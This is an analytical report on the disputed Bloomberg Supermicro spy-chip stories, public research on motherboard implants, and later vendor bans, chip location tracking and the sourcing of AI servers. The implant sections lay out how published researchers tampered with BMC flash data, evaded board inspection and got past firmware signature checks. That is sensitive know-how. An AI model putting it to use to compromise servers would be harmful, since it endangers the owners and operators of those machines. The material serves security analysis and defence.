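In the Pentagon case, six former officials said experts had traced part of the malicious code to BIOS software customized by people associated with Supermicro. The experts found the same code in servers from different factories and different years, but not in other makers' servers, and concluded that someone had introduced it during design. This would require a spy among the engineers but no extra hardware. The alleged FBI surveillance of Supermicro workers fits this claim better than the claim that a subcontractor added a chip.

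The Intel case has the best outside support. Supermicro (2021) acknowledged that an Intel employee had raised a question many years earlier. It said it could not verify the problem but took steps to address it anyway, and had since replaced the update site with a more secure one. Bloomberg reported that the malware reached only two of Intel's thousands of servers, and that two foreign steel companies later received compromised firmware from the same site. Bloomberg attributed the Intel attack to APT 17, a group the security company FireEye links to the Chinese government. Hackers break into suppliers' websites fairly often, so this claim needs less evidence than one about secret chips.

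Later accounts have mixed these claims together. DCD wrote that the Pentagon's servers had sent data to China because of "secret chips", although Bloomberg had described code hidden in the startup chips. CCDCOE's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, an entry in a legal reference work, gives the attackers' method as an extra chip and names APT 17 as the suspect on Intel's authority, but Intel's case involved a download. Writers with the article in front of them confused malicious code in a chip with a malicious chip, and people repeating a secret briefing from memory could make the same mistake.

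### The case for the reports

So many people are unlikely to have invented the story. The 2021 article in particular had sources from several agencies and companies, and some of them risked their reputations by giving their names. The executives' accounts make it likely that the FBI warned companies about Supermicro hardware. However, an agency may issue a warning because of a suspicion or an intercepted plan, and none of the organizations that received these warnings said that it had found a chip.

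The secrecy is also believable. Counterintelligence officers often leave a known spying operation in place to watch it, and a government doing so would not tell Supermicro or the public. Such secrecy could explain why Nielsen and Coats said they had seen no evidence, but only if they were misleading the public or did not know about the investigation. It is a poor explanation for Apple's and Amazon's denials, because neither company had to say anything.

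An implant of this kind is technically possible, but that does not show that one was used. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver judged the attack plausible in *The China SuperMicro Hack* (2018), published on the day of the first article. He reasoned that an implant with two connections could replace some of the data that the BMC, a server's remote-management computer, loads from a memory chip.

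Schneier, who had rejected the 2018 story, was persuaded by Bloomberg's 2021 article and quoted Quinn's account at length. When readers objected, he replied that he was not relying only on Bloomberg's reporting, because he also knew that the Pentagon believed in the threat and was paying for research into defenses. That is good evidence that the Pentagon takes hardware implants seriously, but it had been funding work on altered chips since the 2000s, so the spending is not evidence about Supermicro in particular.

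### The case against them

The main problem with the reports is the lack of a chip. According to the technology blogger Gruber (2021), Riley said on October 5, 2018 that physical evidence existed and that it would be hard to keep more from emerging. More than two years later, Hackett (2021) still asked in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* why no spy chip had turned up in public. Bloomberg's second article included no photograph of a chip or an altered board, and did not indicate that the reporters had seen one.

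The absence of a chip would be weaker evidence against Bloomberg's reports if the operation had been very small. An operation that reached almost 30 companies would have left far more boards to find. Bloomberg's 2021 account, in which the FBI detected chips on "small batches" of boards, is easier to reconcile with the lack of a chip. No server that the NSA altered in transit seems to have turned up in public either, but the NSA's own documents describe that work, and Bloomberg produced no comparable documents.

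Joe FitzPatrick, the hardware security teacher, was one of the few people named in the first article, and he doubted it. He had explained to Robertson how implants work in theory, and was uneasy when the published attack closely matched his hypothetical examples. He told Robertson that the scenario "didn't make sense". 9to5Mac (2021) reported that he had also sent a picture of an ordinary component to show what an implant might look like, and that Bloomberg used it in a way that suggested it was physical evidence. In emails described by AppleInsider, FitzPatrick warned that inexperienced observers could mistake a legitimate part for an implant. Robertson agreed that the scenario sounded crazy but said that many sources had corroborated it.

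A report with many sources is much less convincing if they all heard the same thing. Matt Tait, who had worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ and Google's security research team, argued in 2021 that the second article relied on third- and fourth-hand accounts. He suspected that someone had misunderstood an FBI briefing meant to help companies defend themselves. He guessed that the whole story grew out of briefings about the 2016 Supermicro firmware incident, and that people distorted the details as they passed them on.

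This theory explains how honest people could agree on something false. It also fits Mott's account, since his colleague described the added component in the same month Bloomberg's first article appeared. Pixel Envy suggests that the colleague may have been describing the article. But Tait had no inside knowledge of the briefings, and his theory does not easily explain Janke's claim that two companies examined altered boards. The theory also requires several sources to have been wrong about the dates, because Bloomberg placed all three main episodes before 2016.

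Schneier also pointed out in 2018 that there are easier and less obvious ways to put a back door into network equipment. Altered firmware needs no extra part on the board and no help from factory workers, and the person who installed it can often remove it later. If, as Bloomberg also reported, China already had someone altering Supermicro's BIOS code and could send malware through the company's update site, it had less reason to risk adding a chip that anyone with a microscope might find. It might still have wanted a chip as a backup that would survive a firmware update.

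Other news organizations had not confirmed the story when the second article appeared, although reporters had been pursuing it for more than two years. Weaver, who had called the attack plausible in 2018, wrote that he would not believe the same team's security reporting until another outlet confirmed it. Robert M. Lee, whose security company Dragos has received money from Janke's investment firm, also criticized the reporters' grasp of technical details. Intel, the Pentagon and NASA continued to use Supermicro as a supplier. That would be odd if they knew its boards contained spy chips, though a large organization may keep buying a supplier's products for work that isn't sensitive.

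Given the evidence, the claims about Apple and Amazon are probably false. The claim that investigators found added chips on a small number of other boards is unproven. The claims about firmware and the update site are more likely true than the claims about chips.

### What would settle the matter

Whether the chips existed is still an open question as of December 2026. The charges in the American smuggling case against a Supermicro co-founder concern exports, so they do not help answer that question.

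To prove that Supermicro boards were altered during manufacturing, investigators would need several boards with the same alteration, serial numbers that trace them to particular production batches, and Supermicro's design files for comparison. A photograph would not be enough, nor would a single board with an unexplained chip, because someone could have soldered the chip on after the sale. Investigators would also have to show what the chip does, since manufacturers often substitute harmless parts when the usual ones are scarce or expensive. A chip between the layers of the board, as Quinn described, would be especially convincing because someone would have to insert it while the board was being made.

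Documents could also answer the question. The FBI's briefing material, the surveillance applications or the reports from Janke's two companies should show whether investigators possessed altered boards or only suspected that they existed. Tait urged Bloomberg to publish any such documents it had. Proving that there were never any chips would be harder, because owners may have scrapped a small batch of altered servers years ago. The government could come close to proving it by releasing the briefings, if they turned out to describe malicious firmware rather than chips.

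## Whether a small motherboard implant can work: tests from 2018

After Bloomberg's first article, several hardware engineers set aside whether it was true and asked whether such an implant could work. Some reasoned from data sheets, and others built an implant. Most looked at the small area of a server's motherboard between the baseboard management controller (BMC) and the flash chip that holds its firmware.

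### The link between the BMC and its flash chip

Administrators use the BMC to install operating systems, update startup firmware and view a server's screen remotely, so it is connected to the network and to most of the machine. In *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* (2018), an analysis for the security company NCC Group, Rob Wood calls the BMC the most privileged part of the system because an attacker who controls it can compromise everything else.

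One possible route for an attack is through the server's memory. In *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Theodore Markettos of the University of Cambridge explains that the BMC contains a basic graphics card and so is connected to the server's PCIe link. From there it can potentially read and change large parts of main memory while the server is running.

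The BMC usually keeps its firmware in a separate flash chip and reads its operating system from that chip every time it starts. Markettos counts four signal wires in the simplest version of the link between them, which is slow enough for a modest chip to intercept. He found that the startup code in Supermicro's BMC firmware had an option to load the operating system over the network. If that option was enabled, which he calls "a substantial if", an implant could make a fairly small change to the data and cause the BMC to fetch the attacker's software, so the implant would not need to contain a whole spying program.

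### Why older BMCs accepted altered firmware

A month before Bloomberg's article, Eclypsium's *Insecure Firmware Updates in Server Management Systems* reported that four generations of Supermicro servers, X8 to X11, installed modified BMC firmware without checking for a valid signature. The X10 machines calculated checksums, which detect accidental damage, but anyone who alters the file can recalculate them. Supermicro encrypted the X11 firmware file's headers but left the keys inside the firmware. Eclypsium found the keys and built working modified firmware in less than two hours, before installing the new board's main processor.

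The problem extended beyond Supermicro. The industry standard for managing servers through a BMC did not require makers to authenticate updates, and many makers used off-the-shelf management tools. Wood notes that an older Dell BMC appeared to rely on checksums, and that HP introduced signature checks at startup only with the fifth generation of its controller. In 2019, Eclypsium's *Vulnerable Firmware in the Supply Chain of Enterprise Servers* described the same weakness in BMC firmware that Lenovo and Gigabyte had used.

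A BMC can check firmware signatures during installation, at startup, or both. Only the startup check is relevant to an implant on the flash link, because the implant changes the data as the BMC reads it rather than the stored firmware. The ASPEED AST2400, the BMC chip on the board in Bloomberg's illustration, had no startup check.

### Hudson's replacement resistor

The firmware researcher Trammell Hudson built an implant for this link and presented it in *Modchips of the State*, a December 2018 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany. Supermicro had argued that unauthorized hardware was very unlikely to work unless its maker knew the whole design of the board. Hudson replied that the flash chips are common parts whose public data sheets show how they connect to the rest of the system.

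The wire that carries data from the flash chip to the BMC passes through a small resistor. Hudson replaced this resistor with his implant, so the board needed no new wiring. The implant had only two connections, while a chip on this link would normally have at least six. It had no power supply and no clock signal to mark the timing of each bit, and it could not read the BMC's requests. It had to infer the timing from the data, and its position in the firmware from recognizable patterns.

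The implant also could not send a signal of its own, so it could only turn ones into zeros, by breaking the connection for an instant. A byte of eight ones can become any of the 256 possible bytes this way, but a byte with four ones can become only 16. Most of the BMC's operating system is compressed, so its bits look random. To turn ten random bytes into ten chosen bytes in which 40 of the 80 bits are ones, the attacker needs the random bytes to already have ones in those 40 places. The chance of that is (1/2)^40, or about one in a trillion.

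Hudson got around this by using the flash memory area where the BMC keeps its settings, which was mostly blank. Blank flash memory reads as all ones. As the BMC read this area, the implant changed some of the ones to zeros so that the blank space appeared to contain a short script. The BMC then ran the script during its normal startup.

The attack worked about one time in eight on real hardware and two times in three in an emulator, a program that imitates the BMC. Hudson used the emulator on stage. Failed attempts usually did not crash the BMC, which he saw as an advantage for the attacker because it made affected machines harder for the owner to identify. But a BMC may run for months between restarts. If each restart has an independent one-in-eight chance of success, the attacker has a 49% chance of getting in within five restarts.

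Reading the flash chip does not reveal the implant, because the chip's contents never change. Replacing the chip does not help, because the implant sits outside it. Signals recorded as they leave the chip also look clean, so an inspector would have to measure at the contacts underneath the BMC, on the far side of the implant. The extra board in the counterfeit Cisco switch that F-Secure examined hid its changes from a flash check in a similar way. Hudson agreed with an audience member that the voltage across the false resistor would sometimes look abnormal, but an inspector would have to know which of the board's many resistors to measure.

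Hudson also found an easier place for an implant on another large manufacturer's server board, a debugging connection that gave full control of the BMC without a password. An implant attached there could simply send commands.

### Elkins's firewall and Oberli's network card

In 2019, Monta Elkins of the security company Foxguard used this kind of connection on a Cisco ASA 5505 firewall instead of a server. He used a $150 hot-air soldering station, a $40 microscope and a chip from a $2 hobbyist board, according to Computing's *Tiny $2 spy chip can be added to IT hardware*. The chip was 5 millimeters square, according to Sophos News' *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher* (2019).

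Elkins soldered the chip to the firewall's serial port, which administrators use to configure the device directly. When the firewall starts, the chip imitates an administrator at that port, triggers the password recovery feature and creates a new account. In the abstract of a later talk, *Demo of a Nation-State-Style Chipping Attack on Cisco Firewalls*, Elkins says the attack returns even after the owner updates or reinstalls the firewall's software. Signature checks would not stop it, because it uses a genuine feature and alters no code. Sophos News points out that disabling the port would stop the attack, and that an attacker would have to solder a chip into every device by hand.

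In Kudelski Security's *Build Your Own Hardware Implant* (2018), Nicolas Oberli tested a different part of Bloomberg's reporting, the claim that a server and its implant both sent traffic that seemed to come from one machine. He had no server board with a BMC, so he bought a network card with an Intel chip that several server boards use. He then attached a small programmable device to the two-wire management link that lets a BMC use the network chip.

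Oberli used this link to send and receive network messages that did not appear in the computer's monitoring software. He could also copy selected incoming traffic or divert it so the computer never received it. But the link carried only about 100 kilobits per second, he could not capture outgoing traffic, and the device had no access to the operating system. He also had to change the card's stored settings before the link would work. He judged the method inefficient for the effort, and wrote that an attacker who wanted to control the whole machine would do better to modify the BMC's code.

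### Getting an implant past factory tests

Hudson visited a circuit board factory in Guangzhou and several assembly companies to see how hard it would be to add an implant during production. Cameras at the board factory check the holes and copper on each layer against the design. Electrical testers then check that every intended connection works and that there are no others. After assembly, X-rays can distinguish a chip from an ordinary resistor. Hudson concluded that it would be very difficult to get new wiring, or a part placed between the layers, past these tests. The factory that makes the bare boards also doesn't know which customers will receive them, so an attacker there could not limit the change to one target.

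His own implant avoids most of these tests because someone can fit it afterwards. He said a person with a two-tipped soldering iron could swap the resistor in seconds. The demonstration is therefore better evidence for interdiction, as practiced by the NSA, than for the factory operation Bloomberg described.

Wood thinks that a change to the design files would be largely undetectable to anyone without the original design. Hudson thinks the company that designed the board would probably notice, especially if it paid a separate firm for random checks. Buyers usually do not have the original design, so they are in the position Wood describes. Supermicro's boards are even harder for buyers to check because they have spare spaces for alternative flash chips, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a part in one of those spaces belongs there.

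### Electrical conflicts and isolated networks

A hardware engineer who commented on Markettos's post objected that an implant in one of those spare spaces would send signals on the same wire as the real flash chip, so the two signals would interfere. Markettos answered that the implant could overpower the real chip with a stronger current. Hudson's design avoids the conflict because the implant interrupts the real chip's signal.

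The objection about networks is more serious. Another commenter, who ran a computing cluster, pointed out that a careful operator puts BMCs on a separate network with no route to the internet, so an implant that made the BMC try to download software would fail. Markettos conceded that this part of the story "isn't a perfect fit". He suggested that the BMC might send data through the server's main network card, but this would take more complex code and depends on how the board is wired. Wood thought that large companies with good security would notice strange traffic immediately, unless the implant stayed dormant until it received a signal.

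An attacker might not need to generate unusual traffic. Hudson cited research by an Intel team in which someone who controlled a server's firmware could let one cloud customer read the memory of all the others. A spy could therefore rent space on the altered server and collect data through an ordinary account. This would work against a public cloud, but not against a company that doesn't share its servers.

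Many operators do not isolate their BMCs, and attackers can target those exposed to the internet without a hardware implant. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, from August 2026, reports that the security company runZero found about 86,000 BMCs on the open internet. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management systems* (Plumb, 2026), published a week earlier, reports that more than 36,000 exposed BMCs had a flaw dating from 2013.

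### Changing the firmware instead

Joe FitzPatrick, the hardware security teacher who doubted Bloomberg's article, argued on his site Securing Hardware that altered BMC firmware could do most of what the alleged chip did, just as stealthily and for far less money. In September 2017 he had ranked ways to attack a photographed server board. He put rewriting the BMC's flash chip first, rewriting the main processor's startup firmware second, and adding a device to intercept the flash data third.

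He also argued that hardware attacks are hard to scale. Installing malicious software on 10,000 machines is a management task, but an attacker would have to find people to install malicious hardware in that many. If the attacker instead added the chip to every board at the factory, all the boards might contact the same server, and someone would notice. FitzPatrick had no solution to this problem.

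An implant does have two advantages over altered firmware. It survives firmware updates, which Markettos pointed out buyers often install on arrival. An auditor who removes the flash chip and compares its contents with a clean copy will also miss it. Eclypsium warned that altered firmware can block updates, but an owner can still rewrite the chip with external equipment. An implant could be worth the trouble for an attacker who expects the target to take this much care, but it would be a waste of money against most other owners.

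### How verified boot changes the attack

With verified boot, a BMC checks the signature on its software every time it starts. *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC* (Engel, 2019) describes a design for a newer chip from the maker of the AST2400. The server's manufacturer stores keys in memory that can't be rewritten. At startup, the chip copies the first piece of code from flash into its internal memory, verifies it against the keys and runs it. That code verifies the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. If an implant changes any of the signed code, the check fails and the BMC should not run it.

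An implant can still succeed if the BMC reads its code once to check it and again to run it, a flaw also present in the Cisco switch that F-Secure examined. Wood wrote that NCC Group had built tools to exploit this flaw. *Now You See It*, a 2019 talk by Hudson and a colleague at the HITB security conference, presented a way to change firmware after the signature check on Intel's main processors. Checking the code and running it from the same internal copy closes this gap.

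Verified boot also leaves the BMC's settings unprotected. The owner must be able to change them, so the manufacturer cannot sign them in advance. Hudson's implant put its script in the settings area, and he said the attack would work just as well on a BMC with signed firmware. A designer could prevent this attack by not letting the BMC run scripts from that area.

Some products do not check all the firmware they should. Supermicro's *Secure Firmware with Cryptographic Signing* states that its servers from the twelfth generation on verify signatures when someone installs firmware. But Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, got an altered BMC operating system past this check on a thirteenth-generation board, and the BMC ran it. At startup, the board verified only the first programs to run, not the operating system's core. An implant with enough connections to change that core in transit should be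 able to exploit this gap too. Supermicro issued a fix, and in January 2026 Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reported a way around it.

Those attacks need no added hardware, but the attacker must have administrator access to the BMC or deceive an administrator. As long as such flaws keep appearing, altering firmware remains easier than adding an implant, even on recent servers. If manufacturers eliminate these flaws, implants will become more attractive, because good signature checks block every change to the stored code but don't stop a chip from sending commands through a debugging port.

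### Feasibility and Bloomberg's claims

Hudson showed that a part with two connections can make a Supermicro BMC run an outsider's code. His part was slightly larger than the resistor it replaced, and wires led from it to a bigger programmable chip that did the processing, so it was not the rice-sized chip that Bloomberg described. A government could probably shrink all this. Hudson estimated that about 100 simple processors would fit in the resistor's area, and FitzPatrick wrote that packaging firms in China will put a customer's silicon into a different package within a day. Reliability might be harder, since one success in eight is poor for an operation that depends on a few machines.

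These results refute only the objection that the attack was impossible. They are not evidence that China used such an implant, because the experiments would have turned out the same whether or not it had. Hudson ended his talk by saying he did not know whether the attack had happened, and Wood wrote the same.

Bloomberg's illustration placed the chip beside the BMC's flash memory, exactly where Hudson would have put one. This match may not corroborate Bloomberg's story, because the illustration could have been based on expert opinion. FitzPatrick had already picked out that spot in 2017, and he had explained to one of Bloomberg's reporters how implants work in theory.

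## Vendor bans and the geography of AI server manufacturing, from 2018

Few buyers could find an implant as small as Hudson's replacement resistor, so governments have tried to keep companies they distrust out of the supply chain. Congress's main step was section 889 of the annual defense policy act, which shut five Chinese companies out of federal business. President Donald Trump signed the act on August 13, 2018, before Bloomberg had published anything about Supermicro. China has since excluded some American chips from its market on similar grounds.

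### The American rules

Of the five companies, Huawei and ZTE make network equipment, Hytera makes radios, and Hikvision and Dahua make surveillance cameras. According to *Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act*, a guide by the law firm Jackson Kelly, the ban has two parts. Since August 2019, Part A has barred federal agencies from buying systems in which these companies' equipment is a substantial or essential component. Since August 2020, Part B has barred agencies from contracting with any company that uses such equipment itself. An AI company with a Pentagon contract therefore can't run Huawei switches, even in a data center that does no government work.

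The ban also covers organizations that spend federal grants, as the Election Assistance Commission's *What is Section 889 of the FY 2019 NDAA?* (2022) explains. It exempts equipment that can neither route users' data nor inspect it. Congress was evidently more worried about spying than sabotage, since a part with no access to any data might still be able to shut down a server.

Section 889 doesn't apply to companies without federal contracts or grants, but the Covered List affects them too. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps this list of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. It published the first version in March 2021, naming the same five companies as section 889. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can sell them in the United States, and listed equipment can't get new authorizations. Steptoe's *The FCC's Covered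 List* calls this "a de facto market-entry ban for new device models".

Models that the FCC had already authorized stayed on sale for years. In June 2026 the agency banned the import and marketing of those models if they had been added to its Covered List in 2024 or earlier, according to *Recent 2026 Covered List Changes*, a summary by the testing laboratory BACL. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Covered List Ban* (2026) describes the banned equipment as Chinese networking gear.

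The FCC's Covered List has also grown from named companies to whole product categories, a change the law firm Pillsbury dates to the past year. The FCC added foreign-made routers in March 2026. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Adds Routers Produced in a Foreign Country to Its Covered List* (2026) reports two official reasons: the risk of cyberattacks and a supply-chain weakness that could disrupt the economy and national defense. The FCC added foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots in July (FCC, 2026) and revised the inverter entry in August (FCC, 2026). It noted in July that it can update the list only at the direction of national security authorities.

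These categories name no country, though Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* observes that they are widely seen as targeting China. Manufacturers can apply for conditional approval, and a May notice from the FCC (2026) exempted certain routers this way. None of the new categories covers GPU servers. The router entry applies to certain consumer-grade models, according to Mondaq's *FCC Expands Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Routers*, so a foreign-made data center switch is unaffected unless the list names its maker. The inverter entry could affect data centers with their own solar panels or batteries.

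Under an executive order from May 2019 and rules that took effect in 2021, the Commerce Department can block deals in information and communications technology designed, made or supplied by companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary," such as China or Russia. The department must find that the deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk, but it does not need to find a back door. It used these powers to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024 and to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars in January 2025. Neither decision covers AI servers. The restrictions on car hardware start with the 2030 model year, which suggests that officials expect manufacturers to need several years to replace their suppliers.

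Section 5949 of the 2023 defense act covers semiconductors from the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, regardless of the brand of the product that contains them. Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* gives December 23, 2027, as the date the ban takes effect. Federal procurement officials published a proposed rule in February 2026 and took comments until April 20.

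Lawyers were unsure at first whether section 5949 would apply only to what companies sell to the government or also to what they use themselves, as Part B of section 889 does. According to the National Law Review, the proposed rule cleared this up. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) does not require agencies to remove equipment they acquired before the deadline, and it lets them keep using the banned companies' chips as spare parts for that equipment. In 2030, for example, an agency could legally put a new YMTC memory chip into a server it acquired before the deadline.

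Contractors may find section 5949 harder to follow than section 889. Huawei's switches carry its own name, but SMIC makes chips for other companies, and a chip usually carries the name of the company that designed it. A server also contains many small chips, for jobs such as regulating voltage, that a foundry can make without advanced equipment. The 2027 defense bill that the House of Representatives passed in July 2026 would also restrict silicon carbide chips, which handle high voltages in power equipment. Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) describes a ban on Pentagon purchases of "non-commercial" silicon carbide chips made in China, so the ban would probably not affect ordinary data center power supplies.

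### Europe, and Britain's inspection of Huawei

The European Union's 5G "toolbox" of January 2020 recommended that governments restrict high-risk suppliers in sensitive parts of phone networks. By June 2023, only ten of the 27 member states had imposed such restrictions on Huawei or ZTE. In 2024, Germany agreed with its phone companies to remove both suppliers from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed making restrictions on high-risk suppliers compulsory in telecoms and other critical sectors.

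Britain first tried inspecting Huawei's equipment. In 2010 the company opened an evaluation center in Banbury, near Oxford, where staff with British security clearances examined its products and source code. Huawei paid for the center and employed the staff, and from 2014 a board led by British intelligence officials checked that they worked independently of the company's headquarters. Britain has published more about inspecting a supplier it distrusted than any other government.

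The inspectors found poor engineering. In its 2019 report, the oversight board said that one release of Huawei's software for mobile base stations contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. Some were old and had publicly known flaws. An engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

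The center also had trouble proving that the source code it inspected was the code running in British networks. To do this, it had to build the software from that source and get the same file Huawei shipped, but Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this to work reliably. The board concluded that it could give only "limited assurance" about the risks to national security.

The findings are good evidence that Huawei's products were insecure, but weak evidence about deliberate tampering. A back door disguised as a programming mistake would be hard to pick out among hundreds of real mistakes, and a spy who knew about those mistakes would not need a back door. The published findings mostly concerned software, so they offer little evidence about whether anyone had altered the hardware.

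In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the outer parts of 5G networks. It reversed the decision in July, after new American export rules cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had studied Huawei's products for years and expected the company to redesign them around chips the NCSC could not vouch for. Phone companies had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of 2020 and must remove what they have by the end of 2027.

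### China's limits on Micron and foreign AI chips

In May 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), announced that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The CAC cited "relatively serious" security problems but did not describe any. Retaliation may have been part of the motive, since the United States had put the Chinese memory maker YMTC on an export blacklist five months earlier. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centers in China because its business there had not recovered from the ban.

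The next month, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had ordered new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Sites that were less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. The order helps Chinese chipmakers whether or not foreign chips are dangerous, just as American bans help Huawei's competitors.

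### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a GPU that NVIDIA made less powerful than its best products to comply with American export rules. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow sales again. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the chip. Without publishing technical evidence, it cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in advanced chips, and said that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

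NVIDIA denied that its chips contain back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its security chief, David Reber, wrote that the chips also have no kill switches or spyware, and never should. He compared a built-in kill switch to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s that was designed to give the government access. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Reber argued that tracking a lost phone is different because the owner chooses to turn tracking on.

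The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors it, also told Reuters that month that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. But proposals to add these functions to future chips are not evidence that the H20 already had them. If anything, they suggest that the lawmakers believed existing chips did not. NVIDIA's denial is plausible, since a single proven back door could destroy its foreign business, but a Chinese buyer is no more able to check an H20 transistor by transistor than an American buyer is to check a Huawei chip.

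A hidden remote control would also need a way to receive commands. Blocking all unexpected traffic to a GPU server would make it difficult to send them, though a timer inside the chip would not need any traffic.

### How location verification works

A ping-based check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second and must go there and back, so a chip that replies after *t* seconds can be no more than 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometers away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers, which rules out mainland China.

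The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. The test can therefore prove that a chip is near a checking server, but not that it is far from one. The test also depends on the chip signing its reply with a secret key. If someone copies the key into another computer, that computer can answer from Singapore while the chip runs in Shenzhen.

NVIDIA already has a tool of this kind. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses server data and communication delays to estimate where GPUs are. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out GPUs, to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. By the estimate Tavenner cites, smugglers took over four times that many advanced AI chips into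 China in 2024 and 2025, and they have no reason to install the tool. It is more useful for exposing customers who can't account for the GPUs they bought.

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes the tool as a free service, available as an open-source project, that also monitors the GPUs' health and checks their integrity. Customers can inspect the tool's code, which answers part of China's complaint about hidden functions, but this doesn't rule out hidden functions in the chip itself. In November the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Martin quotes a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, who would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval.

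### Location verification in Congress

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster recalled NVIDIA's staff telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. They never put it in writing, but the company's decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes his account more believable.

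The bill would let the Commerce Department choose inspections or statements from the companies instead of pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about the version a House committee passed in March, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. An owner who knows the date can prepare for it. The Supermicro smuggling case supports this objection, since the defendants allegedly had time to prepare dummy servers. The committee's version gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

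In July 2026 congressional leaders planned to add the bill and two other export measures to the Senate's annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Chinese embassy objected to "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support, according to Politico news relayed by Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Congress had not released the final text as of December 4, so location verification was close to becoming law but not yet compulsory.

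Like a hidden tracker, a function that reports only a chip's location is not a back door, but customers have to trust that it does nothing else. If the software could also stop a chip from working, it would be the kill switch that Reber said should not exist, and anyone who stole the keys could use it. Chinese officials will probably treat the new law as confirming their fears, even though it is public and its stated purpose is to catch smugglers.

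### Who makes an AI server

An American AI data center probably had no Chinese-brand servers before a ban on Chinese brands, so the ban removes few complete servers. Chinese suppliers are much more important further down the supply chain. The table lists the main places for each stage of manufacture, excluding servers built for use in China.

| Stage | Main locations | Mainland China's part |
|---|---|---|
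| GPU fabrication | Taiwan, with some in Arizona | Very small |
| GPU packaging | Taiwan | Small |
| Memory inside the GPU package | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | Very small |
| Plug-in memory and drives | South Korea, China, Taiwan, Japan, Singapore | Large, much of it in Korean-owned factories |
| Bare circuit boards | China, Taiwan, Southeast Asia | Over half of all the world's boards by value |
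| Optical transceivers | China, Thailand, Malaysia | Seven of the ten largest vendors in 2024 |
| Final assembly | Taiwan, Mexico, the United States, Southeast Asia | Smaller than it was in 2018 |

TSMC dominates the first stage. TrendForce put its share of foundry revenue at about 70% in the second quarter of 2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. In October 2025, TSMC and NVIDIA announced the first wafer for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs from TSMC's Arizona factory. At that time, such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona but does not expect to start production until 2028.

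South Korea's SK Hynix is the largest supplier of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the GPU. Counterpoint Research gave it 62% of the market in the second quarter of 2025, with 21% for Micron and 17% for Samsung. Both Korean companies also have large factories in China, where SK Hynix makes ordinary memory chips in Wuxi and Samsung makes flash memory for drives in Xi'an. Section 5949 would allow an agency to buy these chips because it bans chips from three Chinese companies, not all chips made in China.

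China's lead is clearest in circuit boards. Victory Giant Technology, based in the southern city of Huizhou, is one of the main suppliers of boards for NVIDIA's AI hardware. It is perhaps less dangerous than its market share suggests. Hudson found on his factory visits that electrical tests make it very hard to hide new wiring in a bare board, provided an honest buyer holds the design files and does the testing. Boards that arrive with components already in place deserve more suspicion.

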